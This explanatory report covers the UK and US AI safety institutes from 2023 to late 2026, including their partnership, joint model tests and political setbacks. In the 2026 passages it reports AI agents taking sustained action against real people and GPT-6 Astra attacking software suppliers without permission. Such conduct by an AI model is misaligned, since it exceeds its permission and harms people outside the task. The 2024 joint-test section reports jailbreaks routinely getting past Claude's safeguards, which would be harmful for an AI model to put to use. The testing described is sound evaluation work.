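Sunak never complained in public. When Harris came to Downing Street a few hours after her speech, he praised it and told her that she had been a leader on AI. The UK government's *PM meeting with US Vice President Kamala Harris* (2023) reported that he welcomed the new American institute and expected it to "work closely alongside" the British one. It also reported that the two leaders had discussed bias and disinformation, which were Harris's themes. The American account, *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (Harris), mentioned a shared commitment to "rules of the road for AI" that reflected democratic values, but did not mention either institute.

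In his closing speech the next day, Sunak went further and claimed some of the credit for the American institute. He said the agreement on testing models was possible because of "the decision that I have taken – along with Vice President Kamala Harris" to establish institutes in both countries.

That was a generous description of two announcements made six days apart. Sunak had presented his institute on 26 October as a British initiative, and Harris had told her audience at the embassy that she and Biden had established theirs. If the Americans had shared their plans months before, the two governments may well have discussed them, but nobody on the American side seems to have called it a joint decision. The claim was still useful to Sunak because it let him present a possible rival institute as an outcome of his summit.

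He made the same argument at his closing press conference, calling it "a very welcome development" that countries like the United States were setting up institutes. He said they had been clear that they expected to work closely with Britain, "and that was what we wanted to achieve at this summit". This is a fair reply if the aim was to get more governments testing AI, since two teams can examine more models than one, but it does not address some officials' hope that Britain would be the hub.

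Harris was equally polite as she left. She told reporters that Sunak had "shown great leadership" in bringing everyone together and that she had met with "a lot of appreciation" for the American role in creating safeguards (Green, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*).

### Who was ahead

After welcoming the American institute, Sunak told the same press conference that Britain was "ahead of I think any other country" in developing the means to keep people safe from AI. Greg Clark, chairing the committee on 8 November, quoted Donelan as saying that the Americans had plans for an institute but that Britain could do it "a lot quicker", since it already had an organisation to build on. Clark did not say where he had seen the remark.

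Donelan said much the same in public over the following days. On 9 November she told the Commons that the British institute already existed "to all intents and purposes", because it was the next stage of the taskforce. Four days later, at the Brookings Institution in Washington, Chinasa Okolo, a computer scientist and fellow there, asked her whether the two countries' institutes were sufficient, given how much governments still could not measure. Donelan said they were. She said the British one could start "immediately, in essence", because it had the people and the money and had begun evaluating models, and that it would work in lockstep with the American one "when that is off the ground".

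This was reasonable as a claim about testing, because on 17 November NIST was still holding a workshop to get outside experts' help with the American institute (NIST, 2023).

Clark thought Donelan was measuring the wrong thing. He pointed out to Mian that the American institute would give technical guidance to regulators on matters such as discrimination by algorithms and the labelling of AI-generated content, and asked whether the British one would do the same. Mian said it was too early to be definite, but suggested that the institute could, for example, study whether AI models added to the risk of a financial crisis and pass its findings to the regulators. He was not sure that anyone yet knew how to test for that. Clark replied that the Americans were "proceeding with giving direction to regulators" and that Britain was therefore behind.

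He was overstating the American position. The White House had promised that regulators would use the institute's guidance when considering new rules, not that the institute would direct them, and the institute had not yet written any guidance. Clark then turned to separate draft rules on the government's own use of AI, under which each agency would have to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. The draft dealt with uses such as facial matching, asylum decisions and the screening of tenants. It was detailed, as he said, but it was still out for comment, and it covered how agencies should use AI rather than how regulators should supervise companies.

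Mian's counter-example was no stronger. He said his department had already created a standard for public bodies to record how they used algorithms, without waiting for a safety institute. Clark established that the standard was voluntary, that public bodies had filed only six reports since it began in 2022, and that the government's own white paper had not mentioned it. Mian accepted there was more to do. His better argument was that some British regulators did not need directions. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, had already set out how that law applied to AI and had taken enforcement action under it.

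Clark repeated that the Secretary of State had promised to be quicker, "but we are already behind". "On safety, we are moving very quickly," Mian answered. Clark asked whether bias in an algorithm that screened tenants was also a matter of safety, and Mian agreed that safety included problems already present. That made his answer harder to defend, because Britain's lead was in testing the most advanced models. If safety also meant fair treatment by algorithms already in use, six voluntary reports did not put Britain far ahead.

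## What became of the partnership, 2024 to 2026

Raimondo had promised at Bletchley to set up a formal partnership between the two institutes. Five months later, on 1 April 2024, she and Donelan signed the agreement in Washington. It was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what both sides intend to do but which courts do not normally enforce.

### The memorandum and the money

Donelan (2024), in *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, told Parliament that the institutes intended to:

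- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods and infrastructure
- test at least one publicly accessible model together
- collaborate on technical research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across all their work, in accordance with national laws and contracts

The last of these mattered most to the claim that the two programmes complemented each other, because it gave the governments a regular way to share what they learned about a model. Either government could still withhold a result, and a company could presumably restrict sharing in its access contract. The joint test was also a modest goal, since anyone can test a publicly accessible model. The British institute was more ambitious in its own announcement, listed on the AI Security Institute's blog, where it said that the two would "share model access", which Donelan's list did not mention.

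The United States had committed $10 million to its institute, TIME reported, while Britain had committed £100 million (about $125 million) to its own. Donelan rejected the suggestion that the Americans were not doing their share. She argued that $10 million was not a fair measure because their institute could also draw on experts elsewhere in the US government. She added that the Americans could "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their institute.

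### The joint tests of 2024

The institutes soon went beyond the memorandum. In late 2024 they tested two American models before release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They described the work in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each institute ran its own tests, and they gave each company their findings on its model before its release. This was close to what Sunak had proposed at the Royal Society.

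The testers asked the models questions, set them tasks to carry out with software tools, and had scientists watch them work. They compared the results with those of earlier models. With Claude, they also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases using jailbreaks already public, and the British testers found they could do so routinely.

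The Americans published their biology results, but the British withheld theirs. In the American tests, Claude mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice questions about research tasks, but it sometimes beat the experts when the testers gave it specialist software.

On hacking, the two institutes got contradictory results.

| Model | American test: share of 40 challenges solved | British test: share of "apprentice" level tasks solved |
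|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% (best comparison model: 29%) |
| OpenAI o1 | 45% (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% (best comparison model: 46%) |

The American testers put Claude slightly behind its best rival and o1 ahead of its own, while the British testers put Claude ahead and o1 behind. Some of this difference is noise, because Claude trailed by only one challenge in the American test. The British scores also changed between the two exercises, presumably because the testers had changed how they ran the models. In November none of the four models they tested scored above 36%, but when the same four were compared with o1 in December, one of them reached 46%.

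NIST called the findings preliminary and warned that o1 had trouble using tools, so a better-adapted version might have scored higher. The disagreement was a good reason to have two institutes, because either one's results alone would have suggested a clearer ranking than the evidence supported.

The o1 test also supported what Donelan had told TIME, because specialists from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies helped the American institute, and its $10 million budget would not have included their salaries.

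### What Trump revoked and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. According to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the same document revoked many of Biden's other orders. The official text, in the US House of Representatives' *House Document 119-28*, gives the aim as restoring "common sense to the Federal Government".

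The partnership's main loss was President Biden's instruction to make companies report on their most powerful models. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for collecting this information but had not finalised it, according to an explainer by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. The United States therefore dropped the reporting requirement, which Britain lacked, before it was fully working.

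Trump did not close the American institute, which Biden's order had not mentioned. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, pointed out that a further order on AI that month also left the institute's future open. ARI hoped the institute would continue and expected the new administration at least to rename it, and both happened.

With compulsory reports gone, both institutes depended on the companies' consent.

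### Two new names

Britain renamed its institute first. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

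Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise that it would also examine bias, though Hogarth, by then its chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He still wanted the institute to consider risks from AI models themselves, as well as from people misusing them, and had told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

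The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, was blunter than Kyle. He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would make voluntary agreements with companies, test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assess AI systems made by America's adversaries.

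Both institutes had moved away from the broad view of safety that Harris had urged in London and towards something like the agenda British officials had first drawn up for Bletchley. In that respect, their programmes were more compatible than before.

Another of CAISI's new tasks could bring it into conflict with its British partner. Lutnick wanted CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If Britain passed a law requiring American companies to submit their models for testing, CAISI might have to oppose it.

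The scientists still worked together. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* described how both institutes had looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. The companies had given the British team access to non-public tools and details of how the safeguards worked. The institute said the results underscored "the value of UK-US partnership on AI security". It had good reason to praise the partnership, but the access it described was much deeper than an ordinary user's.

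### A joint test of a Chinese model

The institutes next jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their findings on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They mainly tested the model in two ways:

- **Writing attack code:** The model had to exploit 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average.
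- **Breaking into a network:** The model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison measures skill and gives little evidence about which model would be easier for a criminal to use. The simulated company also had no active defenders.

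The institutes reported separate scores in 2024 but a single set this time, which suggests that they were working more closely. But neither needed the other's help to get a model that was already public. The AI Security Institute's blog lists no joint pre-release test of an American model after the one of o1, though the two may well have shared work they did not publish.

The British institute also tested American models on its own. In spring 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step cyber attacks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. It could publish such results only while the companies, and increasingly the White House, gave it access to the models.

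### The White House asks to go first

Trump had by then considered bringing back some of what he had revoked. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days to review new models, with reporting requirements like Biden's. He withdrew it in May 2026, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June was meant to strengthen US defences against AI-enabled cyber attacks, but did not require companies to share information about their latest models. The Next Web reported that the review had been shortened to 30 days and was voluntary. The White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" in a social media post quoted by Fortune (2026).

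In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 24 September, Politico revealed that the White House had asked both developers not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted a senior official's explanation that this was "because they're American companies". The administration wanted to ensure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners.

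Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British. The request also covered models that OpenAI and Anthropic had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

This was awkward for the British government, some of whose officials had hoped to run the international hub for testing. But it was consistent with the Bletchley agreement, which gave Britain no right to examine American models.

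The White House soon reversed its decision. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give the British early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

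The British could not have made full use of the models for part of that time anyway. They had paused their riskiest cyber tests in August, after AI agents in one evaluation took sustained action against real people. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October they had tightened their controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and could resume most of their work. They kept publishing, and on 28 September reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than the company's earlier models had.

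### Other partners and still no law

Britain also sought partners other than the United States. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as Technology Secretary, set out a plan to work with "middle powers". The institute announced closer co-operation with its Australian counterpart in May, and the British and German governments issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. Two days after the Telegraph's report in October, ministers renewed a partnership with Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises shared information, co-ordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges, much as Donelan and Raimondo did in 2024. These agreements give Britain more partners, but few of the leading models come from those countries.

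A law could give the institute a firmer claim to access. Before the 2024 election Kyle had said repeatedly that Labour would make companies share their safety test results with the government. By early December 2026 Britain had passed no such law, and the institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, still could not compel a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British AI-testing firms win business and research neglected subjects, such as how to trace what AI agents do. These changes would make the institute less vulnerable to decisions in Washington, but they would not be a substitute for examining a dangerous model before release.

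On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, by then Prime Minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office published his appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks. In September a parliamentary committee had asked for an AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).
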